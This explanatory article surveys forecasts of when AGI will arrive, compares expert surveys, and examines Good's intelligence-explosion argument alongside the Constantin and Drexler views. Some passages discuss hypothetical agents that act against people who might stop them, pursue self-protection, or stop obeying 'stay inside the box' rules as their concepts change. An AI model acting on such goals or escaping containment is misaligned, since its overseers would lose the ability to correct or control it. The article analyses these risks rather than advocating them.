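# When AGI will arrive, and whether current research makes an early intelligence explosion unlikely

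## What AGI, timelines and take-off mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it. Researchers disagree by decades about when anyone will succeed, and about what would follow. AI research is intellectual work, so an AGI could do it, and some people expect this to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster until they far surpass human ability. Others think an early explosion is unlikely, partly because most AI researchers are working on something other than the kind of system that could start one.

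In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. It is usually a set of probabilities spread over years, and people quote the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. Someone with a median of 2045 may still see a one-in-ten chance of AGI within three years, and so may worry a good deal about an early arrival.

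### Definitions of AGI

"About as well as people" leaves open which people, and at what. A public forecasting website supplies one answer. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question that the site now words as being about "weakly general AI", lists four tests for a single system:

- pass for human in a typed conversation, at the standard of an old competition called the Loebner Silver Prize;
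- score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms, on less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

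According to the question, a typical college-educated person could do all of this easily. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records, used a far higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It required a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation whose work is mainly non-physical.

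Two people can agree about everything the technology will do and still give dates for "AGI" that are seventeen years apart. If both expect one system to pass the four tests in 2029 and the last office profession to hold out until 2046, the one answering Metaculus' question will say 2029 and the one answering the Institute's will say 2046. Some of the gap between published forecasts comes from such differences in definition.

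Under both definitions, the date of AGI also depends on the last requirement to be met. A laboratory could have a system that ran most of its research and still fall short of the weaker definition because nobody had trained the system on an old video game. Under the stricter definition, a single profession that is hard to automate would delay AGI.

Other writers set different standards. The argument in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), starts with a machine that need only be as intelligent as an average human. Live Science's 2026 article *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes ten tasks on which an AGI would have to match the best human experts. The psychologist Gary Marcus drew them up with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, and they include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A stricter Metaculus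 question, in the copy on Longterm Wiki, includes general robotic capabilities, which the Institute's definition leaves out.

### How laboratories build current systems

The current debate about AGI concerns neural networks. As the physicist Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human*, such a network contains billions or trillions of numbers, and training changes these numbers slightly, over and over, so that the network scores better on some task. Nobody writes down the rules the finished system follows.

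Engineers at the leading laboratories first gather an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust a network until it is good at predicting the next fragment of any passage. The text includes proofs, computer programs, medical advice and quarrels, and a network cannot predict these well without learning much of what is in them. A shorter round of training on sample answers and on people's ratings then turns the predictor into something that answers questions.

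The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from success and failure. It attempts a problem many times, and a program checks whether each answer is right or each piece of software passes its tests. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The model doesn't need a human solution to copy, so it can find methods that nobody showed it. But someone has to supply the check, which is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer and much harder for a question like which research project to spend the next two years on. Training large networks on human data and then by reinforcement learning is currently the field's main approach, and much of the disagreement over timelines is about how far it can go.

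An agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last. A chatbot becomes a kind of agent when engineers connect it to tools and let it run in a loop. For example, a coding agent given a bug report opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps for hours. The stricter term *general agent* refers to a system that pursues goals across many kinds of situation by predicting the effects of its actions. It needs a world model, an internal representation of how things work, to make those predictions. Researchers disagree about how much of a world model current systems have.

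Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He points out that existing systems tend to lack at least one of these. Some are capable but narrow, and others are general but need constant supervision. An oracle that outperformed every expert but acted only when asked a question would not meet his definition. The four Metaculus tests, apart from the video game, barely measure autonomy. So depending on the definition it uses, a forecast of "AGI" may not be about the kind of system that worries people.

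### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument that AGI might quickly lead to much greater intelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more than that. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He imagined training it by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, which is fairly close to how AI models are trained today.

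The version that people quote is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, it runs:

1. People build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better machine than its makers could.
3. The better machine is a better designer in its turn, so the next improvement comes at least as easily, and the process runs on until human intelligence is far behind.

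Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The third step makes explicit what he mostly took for granted. Critics have challenged every step, and it helps to know which ones a given critic is challenging.

Older critics denied that AGI could be built. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought can do things no computation can, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that it does not consist in following rules. Chalmers replies that the argument never required a conventional computer program. If the brain is a mechanism, people can in principle build another that does the same things, and evolution produced the brain without foresight. Few of the people who now argue about timelines deny that AGI is possible. Those who think that research is mostly heading elsewhere, or that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, dispute that it will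 be built *soon*.

**Whether the machine can improve on its makers** depends, according to Chalmers, on how people build it. If they copied a human brain neuron by neuron, they might get human-level intelligence with no obvious way to go beyond it, since a more exact copy of a brain would not be cleverer. But if they used a learning algorithm, engineers could usually improve the algorithm or run it for longer. Laboratories now build AI with learning algorithms, which favours Good's argument.

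The philosopher Thorstad makes a different objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*: being intelligent is not the same as being good at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers had cited Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have done what he did. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it weakens the argument less, because Chalmers also gives a version that drops the word "intelligence". That version needs only some capacity that helps to create systems with more of that same capacity, and he suggests programming ability. The explosion would then extend only to other abilities that rise along with programming. Chalmers finds it more plausible that these would include the capacity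 to do science than the capacity to be happy.

The argument for an intelligence explosion assumes **that each step makes the next one easier**, and most of the serious opposition now targets this assumption. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail, with a 10% gain in one generation leading to only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Even compounded forever, those gains total about 21%. If every generation gained 10%, the forty-ninth would reach more than a hundred times the starting level.

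Thorstad thinks the shrinking series is the normal case, since researchers in any field find the easy ideas first. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because the industry put in vastly more people and money. (Whether AI systems could supply that growing effort themselves is what the mathematical models of the feedback loop try to work out.)

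A 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, makes a similar argument using chess. For more than thirty years, computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, but the programs' playing strength rose only linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. If designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence would grow roughly as *T* log *T* over time *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth and too slow for an explosion.

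The difficulty with this is that the shape of the trend depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and each further gain of the same size multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by a constant factor. The same history therefore looks linear in points and exponential in odds. Chalmers, who defends the argument for an explosion, concedes that for any measure on which it works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Chess scores can't settle the question. More direct evidence would be whether each round of AI research, done by the systems from the round before, takes less time than the last to produce a comparably useful improvement. The Princeton post says only that diminishing returns are very plausible and that nobody can know for sure.

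Good acknowledged in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", though he thought this unlikely. He guessed the date would be 1978.

### Three questions that people run together

That guess was badly wrong, but its failure is almost no evidence about whether the explosion argument is sound. When AGI arrives, whether AI research comes to automate itself, and how fast progress then goes are separate questions. Popular accounts tend to combine them. Live Science, for instance, describes the emergence of AGI as the point at which a system could recursively improve its own capabilities, which some say will quickly take it past its creators. A reader could easily conclude that a date for AGI is also the date when AI research will automate itself and progress will speed up.

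When AGI will arrive and whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion are separate questions. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, yet he defended the explosion argument and thought that going from human level to superintelligence might take only years. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but still rejects the explosion. Learning that AGI will arrive in 2030 would prove Chalmers wrong about the date but wouldn't settle his disagreement with Thorstad. Metaculus also treats the two separately. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* covers the date, and another covers the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI.

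Automated AI research doesn't require AGI either. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Chalmers notes that in principle this could start with a system well below human level overall, provided it was good enough at improving itself or designing successors. A machine that excelled at AI research but was very bad at law wouldn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, but it could still start the process.

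Recursive self-improvement does not have to lead to an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from people doing almost all of the work with some help from AI to AI doing all of it. He includes cases where the process only speeds up progress by some multiple, or where the gains dwindle. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since programmers at AI companies use AI to help write the code for new AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the much stronger case in which progress keeps accelerating without matching growth in the number of people or machines.

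Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the shorter the period, the faster the take-off. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a take-off fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. AGI arriving in a given year could lead to a take-off at either speed or a far more gradual one. Thorstad calculates how long a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take at different rates of growth. It would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years, and just under eighteen months in one of Bostrom's models, where the growth rate itself keeps rising.

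## How far apart the experts' dates are, and why

Recent median forecasts for the milestones people call AGI range from 2028 to 2098. Some of the forecasters publish at AI conferences, some have strong records at predicting political events, and some work full time on the dangers of AI. They answered different questions, and one important set of forecasts is nearly two years old.

### What the main surveys found

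The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled researchers who have published at the leading AI conferences since 2016. Its main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, and asked others how likely it was to have happened after fixed numbers of years. It then fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, using 1,714 responses. Newspapers quote the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. The forecasts all assume that science continues without a major disruption.

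The experts' date hardly moved for six years. It was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in a 2019 survey that included some of the same people (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022), and 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). After ChatGPT's release, the date jumped to 2047 in an October 2023 survey, reported by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The newest survey gives 2042. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio describes the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

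*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with the general public for comparison. The Institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting political and economic events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked for the probability that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80% and, assuming they do agree, a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a date of 2047.

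People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. An expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (80% of 50%). The unconditional chance would reach 50% around 2057, if the probability rises evenly between the two dates. The expert would also give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so these views are not a confident forecast of a late arrival.

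The dates on Metaculus are much earlier. On 26 July 2026, it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", the milestone with the four tests, and October 2032 for a stricter milestone that also requires robotic skills. Each date combines forecasts from about 1,800 or 1,900 people.

Leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their definition of AGI required roughly 90% rather than 100%. The middle half of their median dates ran from about 2032 to 2037.

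The most recent answers come from a small online survey of 103 researchers who have published AI papers, which the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. Playtech's Romanian press report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, gives the survey's definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. On that definition, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

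| Who answered | When | What they dated | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 352 researchers | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers | 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 738 researchers | 2022 | Every task | 2059 |
| Sandkühler and colleagues, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
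| AI Impacts, in Portfolio, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| Same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Same survey, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Four tests for one system | August 2028 |
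| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Stricter tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI, with a bar of about 90% | Middle half of answers: 2032–2037 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech, 103 researchers | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | Middle answer: in 3–5 years |

### All tasks and all occupations

The largest gap in the table is between answers to two questions in the same survey of researchers. In 2023, they forecast that machines would be able to do every *task* by 2047 and every *occupation* by 2116, a gap of 69 years. A year later, it was still 56 years. Both dates come from the same pool of people, so differences in expertise can't explain the gap.

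The order makes little sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon or carpenter does at work. A few jobs might be exceptions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice organisation, suggests that people may still want a human priest even when a machine could perform each of the duties. It also suggests that the respondents may not have thought very hard about the question. The blogger thezvi criticises the answers more harshly in *AI Impacts Survey*. Taken literally, the answers imply that machines will outdo people at everything, including AI research, two human generations before the last job becomes automatable.

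The latest survey report says the reason for the gap is unclear, though the different definitions and wording probably contribute. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers about occupations. The claim that "researchers expect AGI by 2042" therefore uses the earlier of two available dates, though the later one is no more trustworthy. The two dates show that a change of wording can move the answer by half a century, which is more than the difference between the dates from Metaculus and the Institute's experts.

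A second inconsistency matters more for an intelligence explosion. The 2023 respondents gave about a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. AI research is one of those tasks, yet 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing an average of respondents' probability curves with a median of individual answers, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. The same researchers gave roughly a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once machines could do every task. They seem to have taken the possibility seriously without working out what it implied for their own profession.

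Forecasts on Metaculus also differ because of their definitions, with robotics and the other stricter tests adding about four years. The Institute's definition is more demanding in most other respects. Its AGI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human, though it has to reach the 90th-percentile standard on only 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. A footnote to the published results instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which requires more skill but is less strict about how many tasks the system must cover.

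### Who answers, and when

Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because groups using the same definition have also disagreed. 80,000 Hours compares three such groups on Metaculus' stricter question. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave about 28% by 2030. As of February 2026, Metaculus users gave 25% by 2029. Timing explains some of the difference, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. But Samotsvety's members had also followed AI far more closely than the superforecasters, and people who follow AI closely tend to already think it's very important.

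Every group has a version of this problem. The heads of AI companies, who in January 2025 were talking of AGI in two to five years, know more than anyone else about the next generation of systems, but they also need to raise money. Safety leaders mostly chose their careers because they thought powerful AI might come soon. Their dates are much closer together than those the conference authors gave in 2023, when the middle half of the authors' median dates ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The safety leaders may agree because they have looked at the evidence more carefully, or, just as plausibly, because they have read the same things and talked to each other.

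AI Impacts reduces selection bias by inviting everyone who published at certain venues, but only about 15% replied in 2023. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. Sandkühler and colleagues tested for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is some reassurance, but such a test can only compare people on what the surveyors already know about them, and nobody knows the timelines of those who didn't reply.

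For the latest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, or 10%. It kept 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio also relays the survey team's warning that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences. If company researchers expect AGI earlier than academics do, the 2042 date is later than a full sample would have given. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field. Both effects could be present, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

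**The age of the answers** matters too. The opinions behind the 2042 date were 21 months old by September 2026. The researchers' date moved by about twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart, so it could have moved substantially again in 21 months. A new survey wouldn't necessarily give an earlier date, because forecasters sometimes decide their dates were too early. On Metaculus, the median for the stricter question fell from about fifty years away in 2020 to single digits, but then rose by two years in the year to February 2026.

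### Doubt and disagreement

The spread in the table reflects both how unsure each forecaster is and how much the forecasters disagree with each other. A single forecaster can be very unsure. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting very fast progress, put his 10th percentile for superintelligence at 2027 and his 90th at 2195. Someone with a range that wide need not be surprised that another expert's median is thirty years later than his own.

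Experts also disagree widely on questions with clear answers. In 2025 the Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the most confident quarter of the experts put the probability at about 81% or more, and the least confident quarter at about 30% or less. It is far easier to check whether someone has proved a theorem than whether a system is better than professionals in every office job, so vague definitions can't be the only reason experts disagree. They also have different expectations about the technology.

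The design of one of the panel's questions has caused confusion. An early wave of the survey described three scenarios for 2030. In the fastest, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and finds new cures for cancer. The Institute reported that experts gave this "rapid" scenario a 23% chance. A critic who writes as titotal pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. The two figures can differ widely. For example, a forecaster who is certain that progress will land a little nearer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one might expect 60% of the panel to choose "rapid", while thinking there is almost no chance of the cancer cures.

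The Institute accepted the point and changed its report. In the new text, quoted in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects "23% of LEAP panelists" to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The correction is fair, but it means the survey never measured the number most readers wanted, the chance that the events in that scenario will happen.

The 2026 AGI question has a milder form of the same problem. It explicitly calls for a probability, which is an improvement, but panelists are still forecasting other panelists' opinions. An expert who believes that AGI will arrive in 2040 but that colleagues will deny it for five years should answer 2045. In the October survey, about a fifth of researchers said that AGI is already here and the rest said that it isn't, which suggests that such disagreements could continue for a while.

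### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI for 2050, but some forecasts of smaller advances can be checked, and AI researchers have tended to predict these too late. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and in 2023 they moved that date to 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI systems may already have been able to do it in 2023 and certainly could by 2024, so the 2022 forecast was at least three years too late. Superforecasters in 2022 also made predictions about the growth of computing power for training that have already proved wrong.

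The Institute's panel had a similar experience while it was still answering the survey. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best result at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within 18 days of the survey opening, METR had therefore recorded most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

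That miss is striking, but it is one data point on a measure that jumps whenever a strong model comes out. The experts could still be nearly right if the rest of the year brings little further progress. Still, the miss suggests that they had not allowed for how much the companies might already have built. On the longer horizon, the median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete 8-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028.

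Forecasts of human-level AI itself have mostly been too early. An old example is Good's guess of 1978. More recently, 80,000 Hours says company leaders have been "too optimistic historically", although they have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. It interprets their statements in January 2025 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. Most people think AGI hasn't arrived, but that alone doesn't show the estimate was wrong, since an event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen. The leaders also rarely said what they meant by AGI, so they could claim that it has arrived.

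Experts' forecasts were three years too late on Python, but it doesn't follow that they will be decades too late on AGI. The underestimates of AI progress concern particular tasks, and the overestimates concern systems that can do nearly everything. Both would occur if AI kept mastering individual skills ahead of schedule while a few harder ones delayed the full set. The record is a reason to distrust late dates for the specific abilities that AI research depends on, such as coding and running experiments, but it is much weaker evidence about when the last profession will be automated.

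It's unclear whether professional forecasters or AI researchers are better at predicting when AGI will arrive. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cautions that expertise in AI isn't expertise in forecasting. But superforecasters earned their reputations on elections and economic figures a few months or years away, and nobody has shown that their skill carries over to an unprecedented technology decades ahead. In the 2026 panel, the two groups' dates ended up only three years apart.

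### What researchers say when asked to explain

Surveys give dates but very few reasons. To learn the reasons, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the people worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The academics included professors and five PhD students.

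Almost everyone thought that AI systems could in principle improve themselves, and only two clearly dismissed the idea. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first gets very good at programming, then takes over pieces of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But their predictions diverged on what happens after AI becomes an autonomous developer.

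The experts disagreed mainly about what obstacles remain. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because such ideas are so hard to recognise in advance. Not all academics shared these doubts, and one professor could see no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

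Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be the harder part. Two argued instead that ideas are easy to generate and that the bottleneck is telling the good ones from the bad. Sixteen expressed some technical scepticism about explosive growth. The most common worry, raised in eleven interviews, was a shortage of computing power, which better ideas alone might not relieve. One company researcher expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe rather than all-or-nothing.

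Company staff said they regularly discuss these scenarios at work and that their leaders encourage it. One interviewee said that anyone who raises them at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers explain the difference in views by saying they have watched the systems improve up close and seen one argument for a coming limit after another fail. The sceptics answer that believers leave academia to join the companies, and that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations may well be true, since people inside the laboratories could have better information and also be a group that was already inclined to expect fast progress.

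The people Field and colleagues interviewed are not a representative sample of the field, and the paper doesn't claim they are. The researchers invited 182 people, finding some through searches for terms like "recursive self-improvement" and others through personal connections, and most did not take part. An academic who had never thought about an intelligence explosion had little chance of being in the sample, so the real gap between universities and companies may be wider than the interviews suggest. Only the first author sorted the answers into themes, with an AI system helping to classify people's positions, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

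The interviewed researchers also said what would change their minds, which a date alone doesn't show. One at a leading company assumed that the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, and guessed that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away, which would put them in the first half of 2027. A researcher at a large technology firm wanted instead to see models get better at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, in areas where the models had not already read the papers.

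## The argument that most research is not aimed at dangerous general agents

Some of the academics Field and colleagues interviewed expected AGI to need new concepts. Sarah Constantin had already named three missing abilities in her April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, and had given a reason to think that few people would develop them. ("Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity.) Constantin has a doctorate in mathematics and, according to Newsletterly's *Sarah Constantin*, has used machine learning in work on drug discovery and self-driving trucks.

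Constantin agreed with the doomers that a superintelligent agent would be dangerous, and that it would be very hard to give it goals compatible with human survival. But she denied that anyone was close to building one, and one reader understood her to expect it to take more than ten years. She withdrew several parts of the argument in a later post, *Rethinking AI*. Other people still make the argument, though, and some of its premises hold up much better than others.

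### What a general agent needs

In the scenarios that worry doomers, a system has a goal, works out that people might get in its way, and acts before they can. Only a general agent could do this. Constantin thought such an agent would need three capacities, and that the research of the time was not producing any of them.

The first is a **world model**. A system with one treats its data as evidence about a world that exists apart from the data. Constantin's example of a system without one is a chess engine trained on one representation of the game, which generally can't transfer what it learned to another. A person who learned on a wooden board can play from a newspaper diagram, because they know the game and not just how the board looks. If a language model has learned only which words tend to follow which, its skill is tied to text in the same way that the engine's is tied to its representation.

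An agent also needs **causal reasoning about its own actions**. To think "I need to do this to reach my goal", it has to compare what will happen if it acts with what will happen if it doesn't. Records of past events often don't contain enough information to make that comparison. One of Constantin's readers gave the example that swaying trees are very good evidence of wind, but shaking a tree doesn't change the chance of wind. A person can learn this by shaking a tree, which a system that only reads records of weather and trees can't do. Constantin concluded that machines would have to learn by intervening in the world, which seemed to require robots, and she expected little investment in training those.

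The last capacity is **having goals that survive a change in concepts**. Suppose that in 1700 an official must protect the fish in a bay, and everyone counts whales as fish. Zoologists then decide that whales are mammals. A sensible official can work out what the job was for and keep protecting the whales. A machine whose goal refers to the old category has no obvious way to decide whether to do the same. The problem is worse for the goals that make an agent dangerous, such as protecting itself. A program that learns it is a file running in a thousand copies needs some idea of which copies count as "itself".

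In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern relays a warning from Nick Bostrom that an AI's definition of "staying inside the box" could change as it learns more about the world, so that it stops obeying a rule it used to follow. Constantin, by contrast, argues that an agent whose goals break down whenever it learns something important will not get far with a plan to take over the world. Both effects are possible, and which matters more depends on whether the machine's goals break down altogether or turn into different ones.

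Constantin's essay also gives an example of the kind of thinking she had in mind, which she thought was qualitatively different from trial and error. Someone trying to fix an object goes through all the usual tricks on autopilot and gets nowhere. Then they stop, look at it differently and see that one part goes behind another, so the front has to come off first.

### Why she expected few people to work on it

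In 2023 thousands of researchers were improving neural networks, and each improvement earned them papers, jobs and money. A researcher who raised a test score by two points could publish within months, while one who spent ten years on how a machine might keep its goals when its concepts changed could easily end up with no results. Constantin assumed that working outside the prevailing approach was "career suicide" and that nobody would fund it.

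The dangerous advance would therefore have to come from what she called "rare maverick dreamer types", people who cared about "true" AGI and would work on it for years without recognition. She also assumed that almost anyone with enough insight to succeed would see that building a superintelligence was a terrible idea. This made her fairly hopeful about prevention. Such people tend to publish their ideas, so it might be possible to find and talk to each of them, and persuade a handful not to push their theories too hard.

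### The argument in steps

Written out, with one step added that it needs in order to reach a conclusion about dates, the argument is:

1. An AI could threaten humanity in the way doomers fear only if it were a general agent.
2. A general agent needs a world model, causal reasoning about its own actions, and goals that survive a change in concepts.
3. Current methods don't supply these capacities, and larger versions of the same systems won't either.
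4. Somebody would therefore have to discover how to supply them, through a different kind of research.
5. The field rewards incremental work on neural networks, so very few people do that research.
6. Research that very few people do takes a long time.
7. A dangerous general agent is therefore unlikely to arrive soon.

The conclusion about dates depends on step 6, the added step, because none of the earlier steps are about time. Someone could accept steps 1 to 5 and still expect a general agent next year, because the missing idea might be simple and one of the few people looking for it might be close to finding it. The argument also needs step 3, because if ordinary research supplies the three capacities, it doesn't matter how few people are looking for them elsewhere.

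This conclusion also does not establish that an early intelligence explosion is unlikely. Constantin's argument is about dangerous agents, so it bears on an explosion only if starting one requires a general agent.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that an intelligence explosion does not require a general agent. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought it was a mistake to imagine advanced AI as a mind. He focused on what AI developers produce, which is systems that perform tasks for customers, and called these systems services. For example, a translation service could become better than any human translator and draw on extensive knowledge of the world, but its job would still end when it delivered the translation.

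Drexler described a future in which AI services multiply until they cover almost everything people want done, which he called comprehensive AI services. The collection is general because one of the services develops new ones. A hospital that wants a system for reading a new kind of scan could ask the development service, which would gather examples, train and test a system, and hand it over. No single system would need every skill, since the collection could acquire any skill that somebody asked for.

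AI research also consists of tasks, so recursive self-improvement could be spread across many separate services. One tool might write training code, another propose network designs and another look for errors in the results. Drexler expected the improvement to become "asymptotically recursive", with the human share of the work shrinking towards zero. This could happen without any system rewriting itself, just as factories use machine tools to make better machine tools.

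Part of Drexler's argument supports Constantin. He argued that self-modifying agents would have little value, because customers could get what they wanted from services. He thought such agents would most likely appear in a world that already had superintelligent services, which could help contain them. If he was right, companies have no strong reason to build the kind of system she feared.

But the rest of his case undermines her argument as a reason to doubt an early explosion. In his first chapter, he calls automated research "the most direct path to an intelligence explosion". On that view, the number of people working on general agents hardly affects when an explosion will happen. Anyone who makes a better coding assistant is helping to bring it about, and incremental research is very good at producing those. The incentives that Constantin described would therefore at most delay the dangerous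 agent, and they could bring the explosion closer.

Drexler didn't think a world of services would be safe. He warned that services could help people build dangerous agents and could make bad actors more powerful. He also left open under what conditions a large set of services might start to behave like an agent.

### Whether people would settle for tools

Drexler's picture assumes that customers will be content with services. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar assumption in 2011 when he proposed "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one. It isn't designed to persuade a driver who dislikes that route. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that programmers could almost always separate the calculation from the action, so an AGI could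 work as a tool, which would be much safer.

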